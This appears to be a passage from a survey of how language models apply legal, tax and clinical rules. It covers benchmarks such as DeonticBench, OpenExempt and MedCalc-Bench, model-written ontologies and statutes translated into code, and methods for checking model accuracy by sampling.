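| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38% | 40% |
| Direct answer with web search | 66% | 64% |
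| Program written in one attempt | 95% | 52.5% |
| Program repaired box by box | 100% | 85% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95% when it could revise the whole program at once after seeing its errors, rather than one box at a time. Judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have scored the direct answers on 50 returns and the programs on 40, so the comparison may not be exact, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

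For tax forms, people may no longer have to write the formal rules by hand, though they still wrote the sample returns that the system used to find its mistakes. Working from forms is also easier than working from a statute, because officials have already turned the law into a sequence of small calculations.

A program can score perfectly on the test returns and still be wrong for some taxpayers, because the returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the programs. Han and colleagues also compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference version. They proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. The model was wrong in six of the seven. In the last, the reference version was wrong, because it gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the official instructions.

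## Applying longer rule sets in law and medicine

Researchers have run similar tests on baggage fees, immigration appeals, housing law, bankruptcy and clinical formulas, and most of the tax findings hold there too. Programs again help most with calculations and with rules that someone has supplied or tested in advance. They help less, or not at all, with questions that depend on judgement.

The newer tests also show that a model can apply a single rule accurately but fail when a problem combines several rules or contains irrelevant facts.

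### Taxes, baggage, housing and immigration

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The tax problems are the SARA cases. Models either answered directly, wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts, or wrote such a program after seeing one or two finished programs for other cases.

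The researchers tested the models on 251 hard problems. The table shows each method's best score with any ready-made model, so the scores in a row may come from different models.

| Problems | Hard cases | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 35 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 33.1 |
| Baggage, total cost | 80 | 47.0 | 40.2 | 95.5 |
| Tax, true or false | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
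| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| Housing, yes or no | 78 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |

The first two rows give the percentage of answers within a dollar of the right amount. The others give macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Guessing would score about 50 if both answers were equally common.

Examples helped most with baggage fees, where the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 18.5% to 90.8%. Every baggage problem uses the same airline policy, so a finished program contains working code for many of the rules, and a model can copy it. This is further evidence that rules checked in advance are useful. On tax amounts, o3's score fell from 44.4% to 15.2% with examples. Each tax program may encode only the provisions that its own case needs, which would make it a poor template for other cases.

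The way problems were selected lowers the scores for programs more than those for direct answers, because a problem could enter the hard set only if at least one of six generated Prolog programs had failed on it. Programs still did better on calculations, but their lower scores on true-or-false tax questions and immigration appeals may partly reflect this selection. The samples are also small. With 28 appeals, the 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from about 55 to 88.

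### Mistakes in the generated programs

One baggage problem shows how a program can go wrong even though Prolog does the arithmetic correctly. Linda flies business class on a $186 ticket and checks four bags. Two are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200. Each bag also incurs a surcharge for excess size or weight, whichever is higher. Three of the bags are so large that they cost an extra $200 each. The other is slightly too big and weighs 54 pounds. If it is one of the free bags, its weight limit is 70 pounds and it incurs only a $30 size surcharge. If it is a paid bag, the limit is 50 pounds and the surcharge is $100. The cheapest arrangement therefore costs:

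$186 + $350 + (3 × $200) + $30 = $1,166

A program that made the first two bags on the list free would charge her $1,236, because the 54-pound bag is third.

Dou and colleagues examined the problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. For baggage fees, at least three quarters of the errors were numerical. For tax amounts, when the models had no examples, 52% of the errors involved wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status, and 35% involved wrong rules. In housing law, over 93% involved wrong rules.

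The housing scores are suspiciously low. GPT-5.1 scored 18.4 when it answered directly, far worse than guessing, so it must have given the opposite of the reference answer most of the time. Some reference answers are debatable. One question asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are "first heard in municipal court", and the reference answer is yes. But under the supplied statute, municipal courts hear these cases only where no district court operates, so a careful reader could answer no. If a reference answer is wrong, good models will keep failing the question, which makes it more likely to enter the hard set. However, the researchers reviewed the set by hand to remove ambiguous cases.

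Immigration appeals raise a different problem, because some of the legal terms need interpretation before a program can apply them. In one case, a company had posted a bond guaranteeing that a foreign national would appear when the authorities asked, and he did not. The company loses its money only if the violation was "substantial", which depends on factors such as good faith and the steps it took to comply. The reference program's rule that any failure to produce the person is a significant violation gives the right result here, but a person had to interpret "substantial" first, as with "good character" in the Nationality Act.

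A model can also search a statute and calculate as it goes. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the rules in a file and let models search it and run code. GPT-5.2's score on hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%, but the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. Attempts that took over ten minutes counted as wrong, which may have lowered the scores of models that searched inefficiently. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, so some of its gain may come from having more steps to work through the problem rather than from searching.

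### A bankruptcy problem with one more step

In US bankruptcy, people can protect some of their property from creditors by claiming exemptions, most of which have a dollar limit. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates problems about claiming these exemptions, together with their answers. Experts encoded the exemption laws of five states and the federal government, and labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that cover them. For each problem, a program selects some possessions and a history of where the person has lived, then describes them using sentence templates that a legal professional has checked. To produce the answer, a solver searches for the plan that leaves the least property unprotected.

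This lets the researchers lengthen a problem without solving it by hand, but it meant they had to leave out provisions that require judgement, such as exemptions for property that is "reasonably necessary".

One of their problems concerns Luis Gonzalez, who moved to Pennsylvania in March 2020 and to Arizona in February 2024. He filed for bankruptcy on 14 July 2024. The model has to work out which exemption laws he can use:

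1. If he had lived in one state for the 730 days before filing, that state's law would apply. He lived in two.
2. In that case, the deciding period is the 180 days before those 730 days, which fell in the first half of 2022. He spent all of it in Pennsylvania, so Pennsylvania's law applies even though he now lives in Arizona.
3. Pennsylvania allows people to choose the federal exemptions instead, so he can use either set.

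Suppose he chooses the federal exemptions and owns a car worth $10,000 and a coin collection worth $12,000, but no home. In 2024, federal law protected up to $4,450 of a car's value and, for someone without a home, up to $15,425 of any property. The car exemption leaves $5,550 of the car's value unprotected. With the coins, that makes $17,550, and the second exemption covers all but $2,125 of it.

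Now suppose he also has $20,000 of equity in a home. A separate exemption covers up to $27,900 of home equity, so the home is safe. But the $15,425 general exemption consisted of a basic $1,475 plus up to $13,950 of unused home exemption. Only $7,900 of the home exemption is now unused, so the general exemption falls to $9,375. The unprotected amount rises from $2,125 to $8,175 even though the home is fully protected, and a model that checks each possession separately will miss this increase.

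### Where accuracy drops

Servantez and colleagues tested 13 models, all of which developers have since replaced. Six were reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These six identified the applicable laws almost perfectly when the person had lived in only one place. Their F1 scores stayed above 0.91 with two places of residence but fell to between 0.69 and 0.74 with four. Adding a fifth place changed the scores little. The length of the residence history may not be the only cause of the drop, since a longer history can also make more parts of the residence rule apply.

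Adding possessions lowered some models' scores much more than others'. In the hardest task, where a model had to produce the best complete plan, GPT-5 solved 90 of 100 problems with two possessions and 84 with eight. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 66 to 33, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout fell from 27 to 4. These counts are inferred from the published F1 scores, which correspond to whole numbers of solved problems out of 100.

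The researchers also added distracting facts, such as a savings account that belongs to the person's nephew or a four-week course in another state. In a separate test, they added opinions with no legal force. The table shows how many of 100 complete plans each model got right, again calculated from the F1 scores.

| Model | No additions | Distracting facts | Opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
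| GPT-5 | 73 | 36 | 59 | 29 |
| o3 | 78 | 8 | 62 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 47 | 61 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 18 | 29 | 21 |

The same distracting facts barely lowered scores when the models only had to match each possession to its exemptions. On that task, o3 scored 0.82 without the distracting facts and 0.83 with them. Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can ignore irrelevant facts in simple tasks but not in complex ones.

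Scoring may explain some of the contrast, because the matching task gives credit for each possession, while one invalid claim can make a whole plan fail. When o3 had to give only the total unprotected value, distracting facts lowered its score much less, from 0.87 to 0.76, so it often seems to have identified which property counted. Reading the failed plans would show whether o3 misapplied the law or only listed an extra item that the checker rejected.

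Early mistakes also carry over into later steps. When the prompt stated which laws applied, GPT-5's score for the total unprotected value rose from 0.65 to 0.92, but it fell to 0.59 when the prompt instead listed the exemptions available for each possession. The researchers suggest that reasoning models learn to solve problems from start to finish and can do worse when continuing someone else's partial solution.

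### Three ways to get a clinical score wrong

Doctors use formulas and scoring rules, known as clinical calculators, to estimate things like kidney function, the risk of a heart attack or the right dose of a drug. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 55 of these calculators by having them read a patient's notes and give the result. GPT-4 got about half of the answers right.

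One case concerns an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has 1.4 mg of creatinine, a waste product, in each decilitre of blood. For men, a common formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine:

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (53 × 48) / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 ml per minute

A model can go wrong in three ways:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Uses the ideal weight for his height, 59.6 kg, although the rule calls for his actual weight when it is lower | 31.3 |
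| Wrong patient value | Uses a creatinine level of 1.1 from an earlier hospital stay | 32.1 |
| Wrong arithmetic | Calculates 53 × 48 as 2,844 instead of 2,544 | 28.2 |

The test accepts answers to this kind of question within 5% of the reference value, so all three would count as wrong. The final number alone does not show which mistake the model made. Adding the right rule to the prompt can help a model that uses the wrong one, and a program can do the arithmetic for a model that miscalculates, but neither will help if the model takes the wrong value from the notes.

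### Errors in the test itself

The answers in the original test contained similar errors. GPT-4 had extracted the patients' values from the notes, and hand-written programs had calculated the scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer five times without seeing the original, and kept the answers on which most runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

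Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases. They agreed with the recomputed answer in 74% and with the original in 20%. These rates do not apply to the whole test, because the researchers chose the cases for their large disagreements. Newer models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the recomputed answers than against the originals.

Some of the faults were in the explicit rules. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the calculator programs. One was a misspelling of "liver disease" that prevented any patient from receiving the points for it. The program still ran without an error message and produced a plausible score every time.

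### Supplying the formula

Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the test mostly measured whether models had memorised formulas, which doctors themselves do not memorise. On a corrected version of the test with 1,100 cases, adding the calculator's rules to the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. This gain was much larger than the one from supplying statutes in the German exam study, probably because a clinical formula determines the answer once the values are known.

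GPT-5.2 then solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong after further guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates from this that GPT-5.2 would score about 95% overall. The estimate assumes that GPT-5.2 would solve every case that GLM-4.6V had solved, but GPT-5.2 never attempted them.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated the errors more directly in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. They had GPT-5.5 write one program for each calculator and fine-tuned a small model to extract the values from the notes. They also ran the programs with correct values, which removes extraction errors.

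| How GPT-5.5 wrote the programs | Right with correct values | Right with extracted values |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, in one attempt | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| From rules found online, with repairs after testing | 94.9% | 86.7% |

As with the tax forms, a model wrote much better rules when it could test them and fix its mistakes. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the repairs rather than the online rules. The repairs relied on eight solved cases per calculator, which may also have taught GPT-5.5 the test's conventions for rounding and dates.

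With the better programs, 146 answers were still wrong. Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of these to wrong values and 66 to errors in the programs. One program had to convert a dose of hydrocortisone, a steroid, into an equivalent dose of another drug. It first searched the name for "cortisone", which appears inside "hydrocortisone", so it used the conversion for cortisone and gave 4.89 mg instead of about 6 mg.

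The extraction errors are less clear-cut. In one case, the model failed to infer high cholesterol from a patient's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and the patient's heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. But the patient also had diabetes, and doctors prescribe such drugs to many people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level. The notes may not have contained enough information to determine whether the patient had high cholesterol.

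High accuracy may not require separate programs. Zhong and colleagues cite a result of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote and ran code for each case. Their own system's advantage is that a doctor would have to inspect its 55 programs only once.

### What a high average hides

The best-known legal test for language models is LegalBench, a large collection of tasks that Guha, Nyarko and colleagues introduced in 2023. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, listed 151 models in its *LegalBench* ranking (2026) on 13 October 2026. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%.

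These averages cover six types of task, including recalling rules, interpreting texts and recognising the purpose of a legal argument. Only some of the tasks involve applying a rule to facts. If the six types counted equally, a model could average 88.56% by scoring 100% on five and only 31% on the sixth. An average over many rules also hides weaknesses. In the clinical study, results were best for calculators that rely on explicit measurements, while a few that require dates, dose conversions or judgements about symptoms accounted for many of the errors.

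A high score on short tasks is also weak evidence of accuracy on long ones. If a case required five steps and a model got each right 88.56% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right in 54% of cases. GPT-5 scores 86.02% in Vals AI's ranking, but only 29 of its 100 bankruptcy plans were correct when the problems contained distracting facts and opinions.

Checking whether a model applies a rule reliably requires testing it on many different cases, including the rule's exceptions. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, which leaves far too much uncertainty for a rule that affects thousands of patients or taxpayers.

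## Having a model write the ontology

A model can write an ontology, from a source text or from what it learned in training, and people and programs can then check the result. Researchers call this ontology learning. It is a middle course between trusting a model's answers and paying experts to build the ontology. In law, the equivalent is automatic formalisation, in which a model turns a statute into code.

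Having a model write such drafts now costs little money, and other programs can find most of the formal errors. But the drafts often lose distinctions in the source text, and a reasoner cannot detect the loss. An expert therefore has to compare the draft with the source, and few researchers have measured how long that takes.

### One contract clause, step by step

*From GPT to Mistral*, by Fathallah, Das and colleagues, divides the work into steps that follow NeOn, an established method for building ontologies by hand. The model starts with competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. It then picks out terms, arranges them in a hierarchy, connects them by relations and adds axioms. A reasoner then checks the draft. Some methods end with a human review. In *Leveraging LLMs for Collaborative Ontology Engineering in Parkinson Disease Monitoring and Alerting* (2025),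 for example, people compare the model's draft with existing ontologies and revise it.

Suppose that one company wants to buy another, and the board of the second company has recommended the offer to its shareholders. Their merger agreement contains this invented clause:

> The Board may withdraw its recommendation if it determines in good faith that keeping it would more likely than not violate its fiduciary duties.

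Fiduciary duties are the directors' legal obligations to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The table shows what a model might produce and what could go wrong.

| Step | Possible result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Competency question | When may the board withdraw its recommendation? | Nobody asks how likely a violation must be |
| Terms | Board, Withdrawal, Likely violation | "More likely than not" shrinks to "likely" |
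| Hierarchy | Likely violation ⊑ Violation | A likely violation may never happen |
| Relations | Withdrawal *avoids* Likely violation | The board's good-faith judgement disappears |
| Axiom | Permitted withdrawal ≡ Withdrawal ⊓ (∃ avoids . Likely violation) | The permission rests on an undefined "likely" |
| Reasoner check | No contradiction | The reasoner has the draft but not the clause |
| Expert review | A lawyer compares the draft with the clause | The lawyer may overlook a missing word |

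If the company's lawyers put the chance of a violation at 40%, the clause does not allow the board to withdraw. The draft does not define "likely", so nobody could work this out from it. Other merger agreements use a lower standard, such as that a violation "could reasonably be expected", which a 40% chance might meet. If a model uses the concept "Likely violation" for both kinds of agreement, the difference is lost. A separate concept for each standard would preserve it, but the model or a reviewer has to identify the difference in wording as important.

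### Measuring lost meaning

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *On Measuring Semantic Preservation in Legal Ontology Learning*, measured such losses on real merger agreements. They had a model answer multiple-choice questions from the text of a contract, then had it write an ontology from the same text and answer from the ontology alone. The loss is the difference in accuracy:

loss = accuracy from the text − accuracy from the ontology

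The study compared three ways of writing the ontology, using 2,346 questions of 34 types. NeOn-GPT takes the model through five stages and tells it that the text comes from a merger agreement. NeOn-CoT puts similar instructions into a single prompt. LLMs4OL has the model find types, hierarchy and relations separately, without telling it what the text is about, and then combines the results.

| Model | Accuracy from the text | Loss, NeOn-GPT | Loss, NeOn-CoT | Loss, LLMs4OL |
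|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.5% | 8.8 points | 12.7 | 17.5 |
| o4-mini | 70.8% | 9.6 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.1% | 11.2 | 8.4 | 27.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.5% | 14.5 | 19.0 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69.5% | 17.6 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | 18.1 | 19.1 | 24.8 |

NeOn-GPT preserved the most on average, losing 8.8 to 18.1 percentage points. Sadowski and Chudziak write that the three methods ranked in the same order for every model, but in their figures this holds for only three of the six models.

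These net losses understate how much went missing. With NeOn-GPT, GPT-4.1 mini got wrong about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly from the text, which lowered its score by 13.3 points. It gained 4.5 points on questions it had previously got wrong, and some of those gains were probably lucky guesses.

The losses were concentrated in questions about legal standards. The average loss was 65% on the question of which standard the board must apply before changing its recommendation because of a better offer. The models tended to reduce "more likely than not" to a general concept such as `LikelyViolationOfFiduciaryDuties`. The average loss was 1% on the question of whether the financial point of view is the only consideration in judging an offer.

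Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that abstraction inevitably destroys such distinctions and that better algorithms cannot prevent it. Their results don't support this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash with NeOn-CoT retained 88% on the question with the worst average loss.

The study also doesn't separate two possible causes of wrong answers. Each model wrote its own ontology and then read it as text, so the ontology may have lacked the information or the model may have failed to find it there. The study didn't use a reasoner, so it didn't test the main advantage of a formal language. Repeating the test with short prose summaries in place of ontologies would show how much of the loss comes just from shortening the contract. All six models now have successors that may lose less.

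### Which axioms models can supply

In *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025) tested the axiom step separately. They removed the 2,771 axioms from nine existing ontologies, on subjects including railways and pizza. They then gave 12 models the names of the concepts and relations and asked them to supply the missing axioms.

| Type of axiom | Example | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
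| Subclass (is-a) | Every turtle is an animal | 0.359 |
| Subproperty | Anyone who owns a turtle owns a pet | 0.106 |
| Disjointness | Nothing is both a turtle and a dog | 0.095 |
| Domain | Whatever flows through something is a river | 0.038 |
| Range | Whatever has a capital is a country | 0.030 |

OpenAI's o1 did best, with an average of 0.197. Adding examples to the prompt made almost no difference.

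The scores are low partly because the test gave no credit for indirect is-a links, such as the one from pizza to thing through food. Domain and range axioms also depend on what the ontology is for. The river axiom is acceptable in an ontology of geography but would be absurd in a medical one, because blood flows through veins. The models had only a list of names, and an expert with the same list might also have chosen different axioms.

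Results also varied by subject. On is-a links, the average was 0.642 for Friend of a Friend, a widely used ontology about people, but 0.218 for one about music. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen papers about Friend of a Friend during training.

Given the weak results on disjointness, a draft can pass a consistency check because the model left out the axioms that would have exposed its mistakes.

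### Complete ontologies in four fields

Fathallah and colleagues had four models each write complete ontologies of wine, chemical information, environmental microbiology and sewer networks, 16 in all. Each model received a description of 120 to 150 words, 10 to 15 keywords, a few worked examples and fragments of related ontologies that people had selected.

Other programs then checked each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and common design mistakes. When they found a problem, the model received the error message with the relevant part of its draft and proposed a repair, up to 25 times for each kind of check. Before the repairs, seven of the 16 drafts were inconsistent and 14 contained at least one critical design mistake, but afterwards none did.

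The repairs did not make the ontologies as detailed as those that experts had built.

| Field | Concepts, experts | Concepts, models | Levels, experts | Levels, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 138 | 51–267 | 3 | 1–3 |
| Sewer networks | 115 | 110–141 | 4 | 2–4 |
| Chemical information | 349 | 32–163 | 5 | 1–3 |
| Environmental microbiology | 8,892 | 92–342 | 27 | 1–3 |

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, since nobody could build a detailed ontology of microbiology from a 150-word description. Fathallah and colleagues were not trying to reproduce the experts' work. Developers can also extend an ontology piece by piece. *OntoExtend* (2026) does this by giving the model only the relevant part of an existing ontology, and reports that the additions almost always had valid syntax.

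Some counts suggest errors that the checks could not find. GPT-4o's wine ontology had 80 relations between things and 72 statements that a relation is symmetric, meaning that if A has the relation to B, B also has it to A. The experts' ontology had 16 relations and one such statement. Few relations are symmetric; for example, a wine is made from a grape, but not the reverse.

### Statutes into code

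Lawyers and programmers normally write Catala programs together. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) tested whether language models could write these programs for French tax law. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), 88.8% of the code from GPT-4.1 had valid syntax when the prompt included examples.

Valid syntax only means that the compiler can read the code. A Catala program for the American home-sale exemption could leave out the $500,000 limit for married couples and still be valid, but it would overcharge many of them. Meaning can also be lost in cross-references. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) tries to prevent this by having the model fill in a fixed Python structure with places for rules, conditions and references to other paragraphs.

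Han and colleagues got much further with US tax forms, but they had sample returns with known answers. For most statutes, somebody has to work out the right answers first, usually by reading the same text that the model translated.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) shows why that is a problem. Four models wrote code to decide whether a Korean company legally counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae compared the results with those of a hand-written version of the rules and with what 1,677 listed companies had stated about themselves in 10,901 annual reports.

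| Rules | Agreement with Bae's version | Agreement with the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the relevant law | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without the law | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Bae's version | – | 89.1% |

Gemini's code looks nearly perfect when judged only against Bae's version, but both disagree with the companies' statements in about one case in nine. Those statements can also be wrong. In a sample of the disagreements, Bae attributed most to missing facts, such as who owned the company, and fewer to misreadings of the law.

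One disagreement did concern the law's meaning. When Korea changed its criteria, a transitional rule let companies that had qualified under the old criteria keep their status until 31 March 2018. It also excluded them from the usual three-year grace period for companies that outgrow the limits. The text does not make clear whether they could claim the grace period after that date, and Bae found no court decision or official interpretation on the point. Where the two readings gave different results, the companies' statements matched the permanent-exclusion reading in 130 of 189 cases.

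When a provision can be read in two ways, a programmer or a model has to choose one, and the code will run with either. Bae cites a method for exposing these choices. Models formalise the same EU provisions, and a solver searches for cases where the versions give different results. A lawyer can then examine those cases, but the method will not reveal a mistake that all the versions share.

*Machina Pauliana* (2026) avoids the problem by having people write the Catala rules for part of Dutch insolvency law and using the language model only to supply the inputs to those rules.

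### The case for distilling an ontology from a model

The strongest claims for this approach involve extracting the ontology from the model's weights instead of a source text. Stardog, which sells software for this purpose, argues in *Foundation Models Know Enough* (2025) that language models already contain the concepts and relations of most fields in an untidy form, and that software can extract them and write them as a formal ontology.

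Stardog's argument is mainly about coverage. A hand-built biomedical ontology might define 50,000 concepts, while a model has absorbed something about millions of entities from the medical literature. Stardog writes that building an ontology for a new area of medicine by hand takes 18 to 24 months, and that its own method would deliver a working one "in hours, not years", with 90% of the relevant knowledge. It gives no evidence for the 90%, admits that it had no performance figures to publish, and expects experts to keep curating the result.

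Jurayj and colleagues are similarly hopeful about law. They suggest that as models improve, they could help to translate entire legal systems into logic.

Distilling an ontology also partly meets Neuhaus and Hastings' objection about inconsistent answers. Once the model writes an answer down, that answer stays the same, and an expert can see it and object.

Some evidence also suggests that cheap ontologies can be useful. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, used ontologies to check database queries about proteins, flagging any query that did not fit the ontology. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three ontologies for less than a dollar each, from a summary of the database in which meaningless codes replaced the names. These ontologies wrongly flagged 1.2% to 1.3% of correct queries, compared with 15.0% for the database's official ontology. The official ontology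 contradicted the database's own data by requiring decimal numbers for a property whose 139 values were all integers.

However, the official ontology caught 18.9% of the wrong answers that AI agents gave, while the three cheap ones caught about 5%. Quality could also vary by chance. When the same Claude model wrote three more ontologies from the same summary with the real names, they wrongly flagged 1.2%, 6.3% and 29.4% of correct queries. A developer who generated only one would not know whether it was good.

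### What expert checking costs

As with SNOMED CT, a consistent ontology can still be wrong, and models make enough errors that checking is necessary. Most of the work therefore moves from writing to checking. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), GPT-4o proposed links between concepts and gave a reason for each. Experts reviewed 429 of the links and rejected 19.8%, including some with plausible reasons.

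Few studies have measured the time involved. Fathallah and colleagues did not measure whether their method saves time. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reviewers needed about one minute per item when they could read the model's reasons. At that speed, one person would need about 6,200 hours, or three and a half working years, to look once at each of the 370,014 concepts in the US edition of SNOMED CT. A full review would take longer, because many concepts have several links and a definition to check.

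The reviewers may also have trusted the model too much in their one-minute reviews. They examined 16 cases in which the model and earlier human annotators had disagreed, and sided with the model every time. The model may well have been right, since its F1 was 0.97 and the annotators' was 0.68. But the reviewers read the model's reasons before deciding, and a fluent reason can make a wrong answer convincing. Having a second group judge the same cases without the reasons would show how much the reasons influenced the reviewers.

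A related task in the aerospace industry shows roughly how setup time compares with review time. *LLM-Enhanced Semantic Data Integration of Electronic Component Qualifications in the Aerospace Domain* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a formally structured database to find out which electronic components have passed which tests. The system took about 60 person-days to set up and then needed about five minutes of human work per component, compared with 15 minutes for a simpler system that gave a model the relevant documents. Spread over 10,000 components, the setup adds about three minutes to each. The researchers estimate that for 200 components or fewer, doing everything by hand takes the least work.

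People check less of a model's output when they are short of time. For *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), two experienced engineers marked generated ontologies as they would student work, but the team lacked the time and resources to evaluate all its results in full. In *Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources* (2026), a model proposed links from an ontology to Wikipedia articles. For one type of proposal, the reviewer looked at the first ten and approved the whole package, leaving closer checks to a later stage. Even if all ten were right and typical of the rest, up to about a quarter of the package could still have been wrong.

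## What can be checked when the ontology is implicit

When a model answers directly from its weights, there is no written ontology for an expert to review, as there would be if the model had drafted one, so people have to question the model or examine its internal workings. These checks can estimate how often a model is wrong on a particular kind of question, and some expose individual mistakes. But they cover only the questions someone thought to ask, and correcting one answer may not change related answers.

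### The argument from Cyc

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that people can trust explicit knowledge because they can inspect how a program used it. Doug Lenat led Cyc, the long-running project to write down common sense in logic, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who criticizes relying on language models alone. They list 16 abilities an AI system needs for people to trust it where errors have serious consequences. The first is explanation. A user who keeps asking "why?" should reach increasingly basic facts and rules, and be able to find out where each came from.

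Cyc records every step of its reasoning, along with the source of every fact and rule it used. In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. In outline, the derivation is:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
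3. People are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can look for the rule that fails. Each rule is true only by default, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Long chains are risky. If a conclusion depended on six rules that each independently held 95% of the time, all six would hold only 74% of the time.

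A derivation can also produce claims that people can test separately. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain led from a mutation through a protein to early-onset osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could look up in the patient database.

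The usual reply is that Cyc shows how much labour this approach takes. Lenat and Marcus put the work at 2,000 person-years over four decades, which produced tens of millions of hand-written statements. Cyc's logic is also so expressive that a general-purpose reasoner is too slow for it. The team built more than 1,100 specialised reasoners and switched off the general one after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

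Few people outside the company adopted the result, and Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* that its closed, proprietary design may be one reason. They propose s(CASP), an open-source reasoner with far fewer mechanisms. It can justify a negative answer as well as a positive one, which would help someone whose claim for free medicines has failed. Members of the team have helped build applications that advise doctors on chronic heart failure and model legal rules with room for discretion. But s(CASP) simplifies only the reasoning, so people or programs still have to supply the rules.

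Cost is a weaker objection in medicine and law than for common sense, because health services already pay for SNOMED CT and legislatures have settled the wording of statutes. A more serious limit is that formal checks cover only what someone has formalised. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, a wrong conclusion validly derived from a faulty link. Rector and colleagues used the derivation to find that link, but only after they noticed that the conclusion was absurd.

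Lenat and Marcus support their argument with examples instead of measured error rates, and the model failures they cite come from 2023. They make a good case that a derivation is easier to audit than a bare answer, but they do not show how reliable a current model is.

### Testing a sample of answers

The most direct check on a model is to ask it a sample of questions and count the errors. The 370,014 concepts in SNOMED CT's US Edition form about 137 billion ordered pairs, and for each pair one can ask whether the first concept is a kind of the second. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 pairs at random and the model gets all of them right. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is:

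(1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup>

If the error rate were 0.1%, the chance of a perfect score would be about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the perfect score therefore rules out error rates above about 0.1%, but not lower ones. Over 137 billion pairs, an error rate of 0.1% would produce about 137 million wrong answers.

The result is even weaker than it looks, because nearly all random pairs are easy. Most combine unrelated concepts, such as a fracture and a bacterium. If each concept had an average of 20 broader concepts above it, there would be about 7.4 million true is-a links, or one in every 18,500 pairs. A program that always answered "no" would miss every one of these links, yet it would have an 85% chance of a perfect score on a sample of 3,000 pairs.

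Stratified sampling avoids this problem by testing each group of questions separately. A tester could ask 600 questions about each of five groups: direct links, links that pass through several concepts, reversed links, siblings and unrelated pairs. The program that always answers "no" would get every question in the first two groups wrong. A perfect score on 600 questions rules out error rates above about 0.5% in that group, which would still allow up to 37,000 errors among the 7.4 million reversed links.

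The tester can then weight each group by how often its questions come up in practice. If 90% of a hospital's questions concern direct links, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% concern siblings, with an error rate of 5%, the overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

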